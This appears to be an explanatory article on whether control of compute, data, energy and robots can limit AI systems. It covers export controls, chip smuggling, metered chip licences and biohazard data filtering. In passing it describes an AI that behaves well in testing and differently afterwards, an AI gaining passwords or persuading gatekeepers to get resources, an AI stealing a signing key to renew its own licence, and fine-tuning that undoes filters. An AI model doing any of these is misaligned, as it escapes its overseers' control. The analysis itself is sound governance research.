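# Compute, data, energy and robots as sources of AI power, and whether control of them can be shared among AI systems

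## What does an AI system need in order to act?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people associate with thinking, such as writing software, reading medical scans or planning delivery routes. Most prominent AI systems are built on a model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust them using huge collections of text, images or other examples. Running the trained model to do work is called inference. An AI agent is a system that acts over many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a robot arm.

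An AI system needs resources beyond its weights in order to act. It needs chips to run the model and electricity to power them. It also needs information, permission to access that information, and a machine or a person to produce any effect beyond the computer. These resources are usually called compute (the computing hardware and the amount of calculation it supplies), data, energy, and actuators (anything that turns a decision into a physical effect, such as a robot arm, a vehicle, a valve or a switch).

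Whoever supplies an AI system's compute, data, energy or robots has some say over what it does. Safety researchers might be able to use that control to stop a system that misbehaves, and governments and companies have a reason to compete for it. Some writers, including the science-fiction author David Brin, hope that rival AI systems could hold one another in check, but this would be hard if one system controlled the resources they all need.

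### Capability and power

An AI system's capability is what it could do with suitable means, while its power is what its actual resources and permissions let it do. A model that can design a circuit board keeps that capability on a server with no network connection, but has almost no power there. Connecting the same model to a factory's ordering system increases its power without changing its weights.

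*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argues that AI's effects on the world will depend more on its power than on its intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge.

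Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the fear of losing control over AI into two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power leads to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step. They work instead on alignment, which tries to make a system's goals safe however powerful it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, accept that capability will keep rising and want to stop it from turning into dangerous power. One of their tools is "least privilege", a rule from computer security under which each user or program gets only the access its task requires.

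Narayanan said on a podcast that power belongs to the system and its environment together, and that the "environment is something that we control" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it could not remove them just by improving its own design.

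How reassuring this is depends on whether an AI system can use its abilities to get resources it wasn't given. A system that is very good at finding software flaws might obtain a password, and one that is very good at persuasion might convince the person who controls access to grant it. People control the system's environment only to the extent that these barriers hold. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize the danger of persuasion, but their optimism rests partly on a 2025 forecast that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

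The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws a similar distinction from politics in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that lead large numbers of people to cooperate, and much less from the kind of strategic reasoning that wins at Go; physicists, for example, do not run the world. A reader replied that the number of copies of a model grows with the available compute, and that thousands of near-identical copies could pursue a goal together in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even notice. This is a fair objection, but the copies would still need hardware to run on and some way to act in the physical world.

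Capability is also hard to separate from an agent's surroundings. A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests a test in which the surroundings change but the agent does not. The agent's intelligence then stays constant while its wealth rises or falls. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) disputes that intelligence would stay constant. It defines intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argues that because performance generally does not survive a change of context, intelligence belongs to the agent and its context jointly. For example, a coding agent that cannot run its code is a worse coder. One can still distinguish capability from power by convention, holding the weights fixed, varying what the system may use, and counting the difference as power.

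### One task, four resources

Suppose a small food company runs an AI agent that looks after a packing line, and a sensor's steel bracket cracks. The agent has to order a new bracket and get it fitted.

Every step of the job, from reading the fault report to drafting the order, requires inference on chips, which the agent's supplier most likely rents from a cloud provider. The amounts are modest. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips.

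The agent then needs data, including the drawing of the bracket, the supplier's catalogue and current prices. It also needs access rights, such as a login to the purchasing system and authority to spend up to some limit. For the agent, money is permission to draw on an account, and it deserves watching because the agent can use it to buy more of everything else.

The task needs energy in several places at once. The data centre needs it for the chips (a server with eight high-end chips draws about 10 kilowatts, according to the figures Sastry and colleagues use), the supplier needs it for the milling machine, and the delivery van needs fuel or a charged battery. A power cut at the data centre stops the agent but leaves the milling machine running, and a cut at the workshop does the reverse, so control of energy is always control at a particular place.

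Finally, the agent needs actuators to do the physical work. The milling machine cuts the bracket, the van delivers it, and then someone has to undo two bolts and fit the new part. On many packing lines a technician does this, filling the same role for the agent as a robot arm would, but a technician can refuse or ask why.

The scarcest of these inputs sets the limit for the whole. Say the chips could process 400 such orders a day, the electricity would cover 150, and the one technician can fit six. The company gets six brackets fitted. In symbols, let C, E and M be the daily supplies of compute, energy and actuator time, and c, e and m the amounts that one bracket takes. The number finished is then

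n = min(C/c, E/e, M/m)

as long as the agent has the drawing and the right to buy, and n = 0 if it lacks either. Doubling the chips lifts the first term to 800 and leaves n at six. Cutting any one term to zero stops the work, however plentiful the rest.

The formula is strict because it allows no substitution, but real tasks usually allow some. Without the drawing, the agent might work out the dimensions from a photograph, using extra compute to make up for the missing data. Without the technician, the line manager might fit the part. Where substitutes exist, withholding a resource makes the task slower or more expensive but may not prevent it. Timing also matters, because switching off the agent's chips after the supplier has the order does not stop the delivery.

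Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate things, above all more resources. The reasoning is that compute, money, access and control of machines help with almost any goal, whether that is fitting brackets or curing a disease, so any goal-directed system has a reason to want more of whichever it is short of.

Theorems support versions of this for idealised agents, but an agent can have a reason to want something without having a successful plan to take it. The familiar example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that sets out to take over all the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no organisation would give such a system consequential powers, because it would fail smaller tests much earlier. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips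 as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, it would immediately be shut down and redesigned. They call the catastrophic version of the risk speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

Their filter seems weakest against a system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards. They acknowledge that this could happen and that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem for testing and monitoring to handle. Someone who is less confident in the tests has more reason to care about who controls the resources.

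### What makes a resource a good lever

A lever here is a resource that its holder can grant or withhold to raise or lower an AI system's capacity to act. Some resources make much better levers than others. Sastry and colleagues, who argue for governing AI through compute, look for four properties, the last of which contains two ideas worth separating.

The resource should be detectable, so that outsiders can tell who has it. A data centre the size of several football fields is hard to hide, while a copy of the bracket drawing fits on a memory stick. The resource should be excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. It should also be measurable, because a limit has to be set in some unit. Chips and kilowatt-hours are easy to count, but a gigabyte of data may be very valuable or worthless. It helps if few parties hold or produce the resource, since a rule then has to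 bind only those few. Finally, the resource should be hard to replace. Sastry and colleagues consider whether new producers could quickly make more of the same thing, but a party may also be able to do the job with something else, as when the photograph stands in for the drawing.

Their paper rates the main inputs to AI development, and the trained model that comes out, as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
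|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements by people who had a thesis to defend. The paper concedes that its focus on deep learning, which uses an unusually large amount of compute for AI, biases it towards finding compute important. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and two other contributors add that several co-authors worked at the AI developer OpenAI, and they call suspicion about this healthy. But the contrast between chips and files does not depend on where the co-authors worked.

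The table does not cover electricity or actuators. By the same tests, electricity is easy to meter and to switch off at a given site, but many parties can generate it. Access to actuators can be blocked one at a time. Locking the only milling machine in the workshop gives strong control over whether one bracket gets made, but little control over AI systems in general, because there are many other machines and many people who will do a job for pay.

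### Rival and non-rival resources

Excludability is different from rivalry. A resource is rival if one party's use makes it unavailable to others. A chip running one company's calculation cannot run another's at the same time, and a kilowatt-hour can be used only once. Data is non-rival because a thousand agents can read the same drawing, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. A trade secret is non-rival but still excludable, as long as its owner keeps it secret. Some rival resources, such as fish in the open sea, are hard to keep others from using. These are called common-pool resources, and overuse depletes them.

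Stolen compute is easier to recover than stolen data. Intruders can break into a data centre and use its chips, but Sastry and colleagues note that the owner can expel them fairly easily after detecting them, and so regain all of the compute. When someone steals a file by copying it, both the owner and the thief have it afterwards. Contracts and criminal law may discourage further copying, though they work badly across borders. Access rights are only partly recoverable, since a company can cancel an agent's login but cannot make it return what it has already read and stored elsewhere.

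Like data, model weights can be copied by anyone who has them, but every running copy needs chips. Whoever controls the hardware therefore still has some control over a leaked model, at least if the model is too large for ordinary computers.

### Two meanings of sharing

Proposals to "share" AI resources conflate two different arrangements. The first divides the resource itself among AI systems, for instance by giving three competing systems a third of the chips each. This makes sense mainly for rival resources, meaning those that one system's use makes unavailable to others. Dividing a drawing into thirds would not be useful, although access to it can be limited to some systems.

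The other arrangement divides the authority to grant or cut the resource. Even if there is only one cluster of chips running one AI system, several parties must agree before it runs. Heim and colleagues describe how this might work for very risky training runs. A cryptographic protocol would spread control of a metaphorical "start switch" among many actors, who would cast digital votes and vetoes. They call the idea speculative, and cite as a precedent the permissive action links that guard nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. The idea appeals to them because a single regulator, government or company in charge of large amounts of compute could abuse that position.

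The voting rule determines how many holders it takes to stop the system. With five holders, three of whom must approve a run, any three can block it by refusing. If all five must approve, one refusal is enough. But if the system runs by default and three of the five must agree to cut it off, three holders can keep it running by doing nothing, whether because they have taken bribes or because they cannot decide.

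Compute can be shared among AI systems without being shared among the organisations that control it, and vice versa. Three rival AI systems may have equal shares of compute but rent it all from the same cloud provider, which can switch off any or all of them. Heim and colleagues mention steering compute towards academics, start-ups and poorer countries, which would spread it much more widely. But if every recipient used its share to run copies of the same model, there would still be only one independent AI system.

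## How far does control of computing power limit an AI system?

Control of compute strongly limits how much an AI system can do at once, because every running copy of a model occupies chips. It does less to limit who can build a system of a given ability, because the compute required keeps falling. It is least effective against systems small enough to run on a few chips.

### Training needs a total, inference needs a rate

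A training run needs a fixed total of arithmetic before there is anything worth using. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Sastry and colleagues explain that the total depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how often the developer reuses that data. The time a run takes is

T = F / (K × r × u)

where F is the total FLOP, K is the number of chips, r is the peak FLOP per second of one chip, and u is the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice.

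Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s would finish a very large training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days, while 1,000 would need about 79 years. A developer with only 1,000 chips therefore cannot do this run in any useful time, but taking chips away after a run has ended does not undo it.

Inference takes a small amount of arithmetic for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes, and has no fixed total of computation to complete. Limiting the computing power for inference therefore limits how many tokens can be processed per second, and with it how many agents can work at the same time. Such a limit can start at any time after training and applies even to a stolen model, but it lasts only as long as the chips stay out of reach.

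Developers use the same stock of chips to serve their products and to do research and development. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that caps only final training runs would not limit those experiments.

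### How many copies can run at once?

The number of agents that a set of chips can run is

N = K × q / a

where K is the number of chips, q is the tokens per second that each chip produces, and a is the tokens per second that each agent uses. As an illustration with invented figures, 100,000 chips at 1,000 tokens per second, with 50 for each agent, run 2 million agents.

Published figures now allow a better estimate. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch modelled the arithmetic and the movement of data inside the chips, then corrected its calculations against 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core design.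 It assumed that 35 tokens per second is the slowest speed users find acceptable. The last column here shows the token output divided by that speed.

| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Output tokens per second, one chip | Agents at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 170 million |
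| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 150 | 14 million |

The number of agents falls so steeply because they can share only part of the chips' work. To write each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, but one reading can serve hundreds of agents. The chips must also read each agent's stored record of its text so far, which can't be shared in this way. As the text gets longer, this record grows, and so does the arithmetic that relates new text to old. An agent in the middle of a long software project therefore takes up about 40 times as much of a chip as one that handles short requests.

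The middle row agrees well with a direct measurement. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays the recorded work of coding agents and adds agents until the service becomes too slow. The agents read 27,000 tokens per request on average. Nvidia reports that a GB300 chip sustained 57.5 agents at 30 tokens per second each, while Epoch's figures imply about 50 per chip at 35 tokens per second. The benchmark used a different model and Nvidia tuned the set-up, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that tens of coding agents per chip is about right. Bulk processing can go much faster. In a test that StorageReview describes, 288 GB300 chips running the model DeepSeek-R1 produced about 2.5 million tokens per second, or 8,700 each.

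A single AI system has only some of the world's chips. OpenAI could have about 18 million coding agents working at once if it ran a model like Kimi K2.6 on half of the compute it had at the end of 2025. This assumes that its chips performed like those in Epoch's estimate, which are from the Blackwell generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. The number for OpenAI's best model is probably lower, since Epoch guesses that GPT-5.5 is considerably larger than Kimi K2.6.

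Halving the chips halves the number of agents, so control of compute limits inference predictably. Total tokens per second is a better measure of what compute lets a system do than the number of agents. A speed of 35 tokens per second suits a person waiting for an answer, but agents working unattended could run at a tenth of that speed. Ten times as many could then run on the same chips, if memory allowed, without doing more work in total.

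Epoch estimates that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold each year, so an AI system with a constant share of the world's chips could run more than eleven times as many copies after two years. Demand seems to be growing faster, at around tenfold a year, though the evidence is imperfect, so AI companies compete for compute. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

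### Who makes the chips and who owns them?

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues rated compute as highly detectable, excludable and quantifiable, with a highly concentrated supply. They expected these properties to help governments see who is building powerful systems, steer compute towards uses they favour, and enforce prohibitions. Each property is worth checking against what has happened since then.

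Chip production remains highly concentrated. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists the bottlenecks in *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and only a few firms, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. Huawei also makes AI chips in China, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* includes in its totals.

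Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated, and becoming more so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute by then, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* notes that Google depends less on Nvidia than the others because about three quarters of its compute comes from chips it designed.

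The companies that build the best-known AI systems often rent their compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
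| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on rented chips, which their landlords could cut off. Google's and Meta's laboratories mostly use their parent companies' chips, which no outside business can simply switch off. Some landlords are also competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI). With part of a second site included, the rent may reach 15 billion dollars a year.

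The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves a lot of hardware that other systems could run on, though this may change. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the total and grow their compute a third faster than everyone else would double their share in two and a half years and hold around 80% within five.

### Can a government keep chips away from someone?

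The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for several years, though it has both tightened and loosened the restrictions in that time. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export chips at the level of Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains.

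Smugglers have found ways around the controls. They commonly send chips through Malaysia or another country that can import them legally, where a shell company relabels the chips, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. About 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, according to an estimate in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. The same article, which supports stricter enforcement, reports that the Commerce Department had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

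That estimate equals perhaps 2% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2024, if every smuggled chip matched an H100. But a single cluster of 140,000 H100s could complete the 10²⁷ FLOP training run described above in about seven months. Smuggled chips usually go to many buyers, which makes such a cluster hard to assemble, but enough chips clearly get past export controls to matter for training.

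A buyer may also not need to own the chips, since a company in China can rent time on a data centre in Malaysia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

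The rule covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts to serve such a company. It also counts sites that pool their computing as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips between buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that if a data centre won't say enough about its customers, the exporter must assume that it serves such a company. Enforcement will depend on how well data centres know who is behind each account, which is much harder to check than a shipment of chips.

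### Finding chips and measuring what they can do

Large data centres are easy to find, partly because they draw so much electricity, but outsiders know much less about what happens inside them. Epoch's estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, and its figures for Chinese companies exclude smuggled chips.

Location checks could help detect smuggled chips. Many modern AI chips can prove their identity with a cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs it and replies, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer without extracting its key. According to Transformer,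 developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. A House committee approved it in March 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The checks would show where a chip is but not who is using it, a limit the Atlantic Council acknowledges.

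The rated speed of chips is also an unreliable guide to how many agents the chips can run. In the coding benchmark, an H200 ran 1.4 agents and a GB300 ran 57.5, a 41-fold difference, although Epoch's figures suggest that a Blackwell chip does only two to three times as much basic arithmetic as an H200. Artificial Analysis cautions that nobody from Nvidia had tuned the H200 set-up, so the real gap may be smaller. At the benchmark's rates, a legal threshold of 750 H200s allows about 1,000 coding agents, and newer chips with the same total rated computing power would allow many more. Rated speed may be a better guide for training, where the total arithmetic matters more directly.

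### Three ways to cut compute off

Refusing to sell chips to an AI developer works slowly, because the developer's existing chips and the agents on them keep running. It does more to restrict the next training run than to stop a system that already exists. The lost growth is still serious in the current market. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a developer that began the year level with its rivals and received no new chips would have ended it with about a third of their compute, if they kept pace with the market.

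A cloud provider can act much faster. It can cancel a customer's access and shut down the machines, which stops every copy running there. Copies on other providers' machines or the customer's own hardware keep running. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed with Amazon and Google, so several companies would have to act to stop all of its systems, and each would lose a very large customer. If an AI agent is using a stolen login, the provider must first notice that the account is no longer doing what its owner wants. Legal orders may also be slow. The November rule gives data centres that already serve the restricted companies 90 days to get a licence.

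Aguirre proposes a licence that expires unless it is renewed. Each chip would contain a secret key and check for a signed permission from a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip. The permission would cover a fixed amount of work, measured in time, FLOP or tokens. The chip would count down as it works and stop at zero unless a new permission had arrived. The governor could therefore turn a system off by withholding the next permission. The system could keep running for at most the amount of work left on the licence divided by the chip's speed. For example, an H100 with permission for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would stop after about a day at full speed.

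A metered licence stops an AI system unless someone grants it further permission to run, whereas the usual cloud account lets it run until someone intervenes. However, a fault at the governor could halt every hospital or bank that depends on the chips. A single governor would also hold a great deal of power, and Aguirre suggests that several parties could be required to sign each permission.

He notes that Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone and that some computer makers already sell processing power that customers unlock later. He believes that existing AI chips contain the hardware for a first version of the lock. The comparison with phones may be too optimistic, because a phone's honest owner wants the lock to work, while a data centre's operator might want to break it and would have the chips, a laboratory and plenty of time. The lock would not affect older chips that never received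 it, and an AI system that could deceive the governor or steal its signing key could renew its own licence.

Aguirre combines the licences with legal limits on any one AI system. He would start by capping all the compute that goes into a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed cap equals the peak output of about 100,000 H100s, so it would still allow a very large number of agents. He wants the limits mainly to prevent superintelligence, and accepts that they might still allow some dangerous and powerful systems.

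### What weakens the lever

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If this efficiency triples every year, a developer under a fixed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could, after two years, train a model that once required 9 × 10²⁷. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the government would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three. Aguirre cites a slower rate of 2.5 times a year, from a study of image recognition, and accepts that even this would soon make a compute limit useless if it held for the most capable systems.

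Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. If training efficiency also tripled each year, the price of training a model of a given ability would fall about 15-fold in two years.

How much better algorithms weaken control of compute depends on the purpose of the control. If the United States wants to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, better algorithms help both sides, and whoever has more chips can still train the better model. But if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. Having less compute might slow research on better algorithms, because developers use many of their chips for experiments. Efficiency gains also weaken control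 of inference, because smaller models can do work that used to need large ones and more copies then fit on each chip, although a system still needs chips to run any copies.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, undo training control more completely. Someone else has already paid for the training, so users need only enough chips for inference. In May 2026 Epoch AI considered Kimi K2.6 the most capable open model and placed it close to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. That put the best open model at most about nine months behind the best closed ones. A restriction that only stops a developer from training a model as good as last year's best may therefore achieve very little, because the developer can probably download a similar one. US policy has also moved away from controlling weights directly. The November rule formally removed an export control on them that the government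 had never enforced.

That leaves control of inference hardware, which works much better against large operations than small ones. Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, so they fit in the memory of three GB200 chips, with a little room left for the model's working text. A hundred such chips could run about 5,000 coding agents, by Epoch's figures. A hundred chips only just reach the computing speed at which Aguirre would require an operator to report, and they fall well below the threshold in the American rule. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls, to protect privacy and ordinary users. This is sensible, but it would let someone run hundreds or thousands of capable agents without coming under the controls.

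Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Normally they keep the chips close together, because the chips have to exchange so much information. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights, that an update to all of them takes up 2 terabytes, and that the link between two sites carries 100 gigabits per second. One exchange then takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds of computing and the sites exchange updates after every step, they spend about 94% of their time waiting, compared with about 3% if they exchange updates only once every 500 steps. The copies of the model at each site diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more steps to get an equally good model.

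Spreading a training run across sites makes it harder to detect and gets around limits on how many chips may be connected. Aguirre includes such limits among his hardware controls, which work only if large models need very fast connections. A distributed run still needs at least as much total computation, so metered licences and sales restrictions would still constrain it. Inference has always depended less on a single site, because copies of a model can work in different countries with hardly any communication between them.

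Some dangerous systems need little compute. Sastry and colleagues warn about small, specialised models, and Aguirre gives the example of an AI system expert only in virology. If such a model can be trained and run on a few ordinary servers, control of compute does not restrict either step, and specialised training data may be the scarcer input.

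## How far does withholding data limit an AI system?

A virology model that runs on a few ordinary servers still needs virology data to learn from, so withholding data can restrict some systems that controlling chips would not. Withholding data works best while few people hold it, and much less well once copies are circulating. Permission to use an account or a database is different, because whoever grants it can usually revoke it.

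### Three things called data

Training data is the text, images or measurements from which a model learns. The developer can leave some of it out, and a laboratory or publisher can refuse to release it. A model trained without that data will be worse at whatever it would have learned from it, but withholding the data has no effect on a model that has already learned from it.

While it works, an agent also needs live information, such as today's prices or a patient's record, and access rights, such as a login or authority to spend. The organisation that runs the database or account can withhold both. If it does, the agent keeps its skills but can no longer see or change anything there.

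An AI system depends on its stored weights and memory to continue, and whoever controls the storage can lock or delete both. Memory here means the notes an agent saves between sessions. Its weights normally stay the same as it works, so an agent that loses its notes has to start its job again. A system whose only set of weights is gone cannot run.

Deleting one copy of the weights achieves little if others exist. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. The company withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that is an open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

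Limits on outgoing traffic can make a model's weights harder to steal. A 500-gigabyte model takes a little over an hour to send at 1 gigabit per second but more than four days at 10 megabits per second, so a slower connection gives the owner more time to notice the theft.

### What a model loses when its training data is filtered

Much of the evidence on filtering concerns knowledge related to biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their software searched every document for terms taken from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the final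 phase to a small classifier, which restored roughly half of them. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about risky biology, they scored no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could see all the options together, but that format makes it easier to score well without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the standard four-option test.

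Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further) on the missing material. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That protection is limited, because 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text the models had learned from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with suitable text could undo the filter for less than 100 dollars of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the extra computing is cheap but expect good data to be harder to get. Even the documents and test questions they borrowed as fairly harmless stand-ins had cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce.

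Filtering has had weaker effects elsewhere. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The model's score on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's small lead over guessing. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They conclude that it works better on whole fields of science than on niche topics or on behaviours such as toxic language. Hacking is a difficult case because defending computers takes the same knowledge.

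A finer filter can remove more unwanted knowledge with the same damage to other knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for unwanted knowledge. An article about farming could stay in the training data without its sentence about food poisoning. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. These fractions measure how little medicine the model learned, and an attacker could teach it the missing medicine with much less computing than a reader might infer from them.

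Maiwald and colleagues compared protein models trained with and without viral protein sequences, testing how well they predicted the effects of mutations. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. For viral proteins, the improvement from the smallest model to the largest was only 36% as large when viral sequences were left out of training as when they were included. For other proteins, the improvement was the same in both cases.

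But the damage was very uneven across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of it, while predictions for influenza's family hardly changed. Training the largest model on the missing sequences then restored its performance. This cost at most $79 and took roughly 0.4% of the original training's computing.

In both studies, filtering did more damage to larger models, but the results differ on whether that damage was also harder to undo. The fine-tuning needed to undo it, as a share of the original training, fell with size in the medical models and rose in the protein models. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear which trend would hold at that scale.

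A developer's filter also has no effect on a competitor's model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related material among its priorities.

### The missing material can come back at run time

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But no safeguard they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

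An agent with a search tool can find a passage that was withheld from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model may add little. This seems right when the person needs a single fact, but less so when an agent can read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together. Withholding training data limits such an agent much less if the same material is easy to find online.

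*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) describes a way to use simulated search engines and databases to train models not to look up what they have been made to forget. The training has to change the model itself because its developer cannot control which tools people attach after release. Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies treat data filtering as a robust solution. He predicts in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve.

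### Tiered access to hazardous biological data

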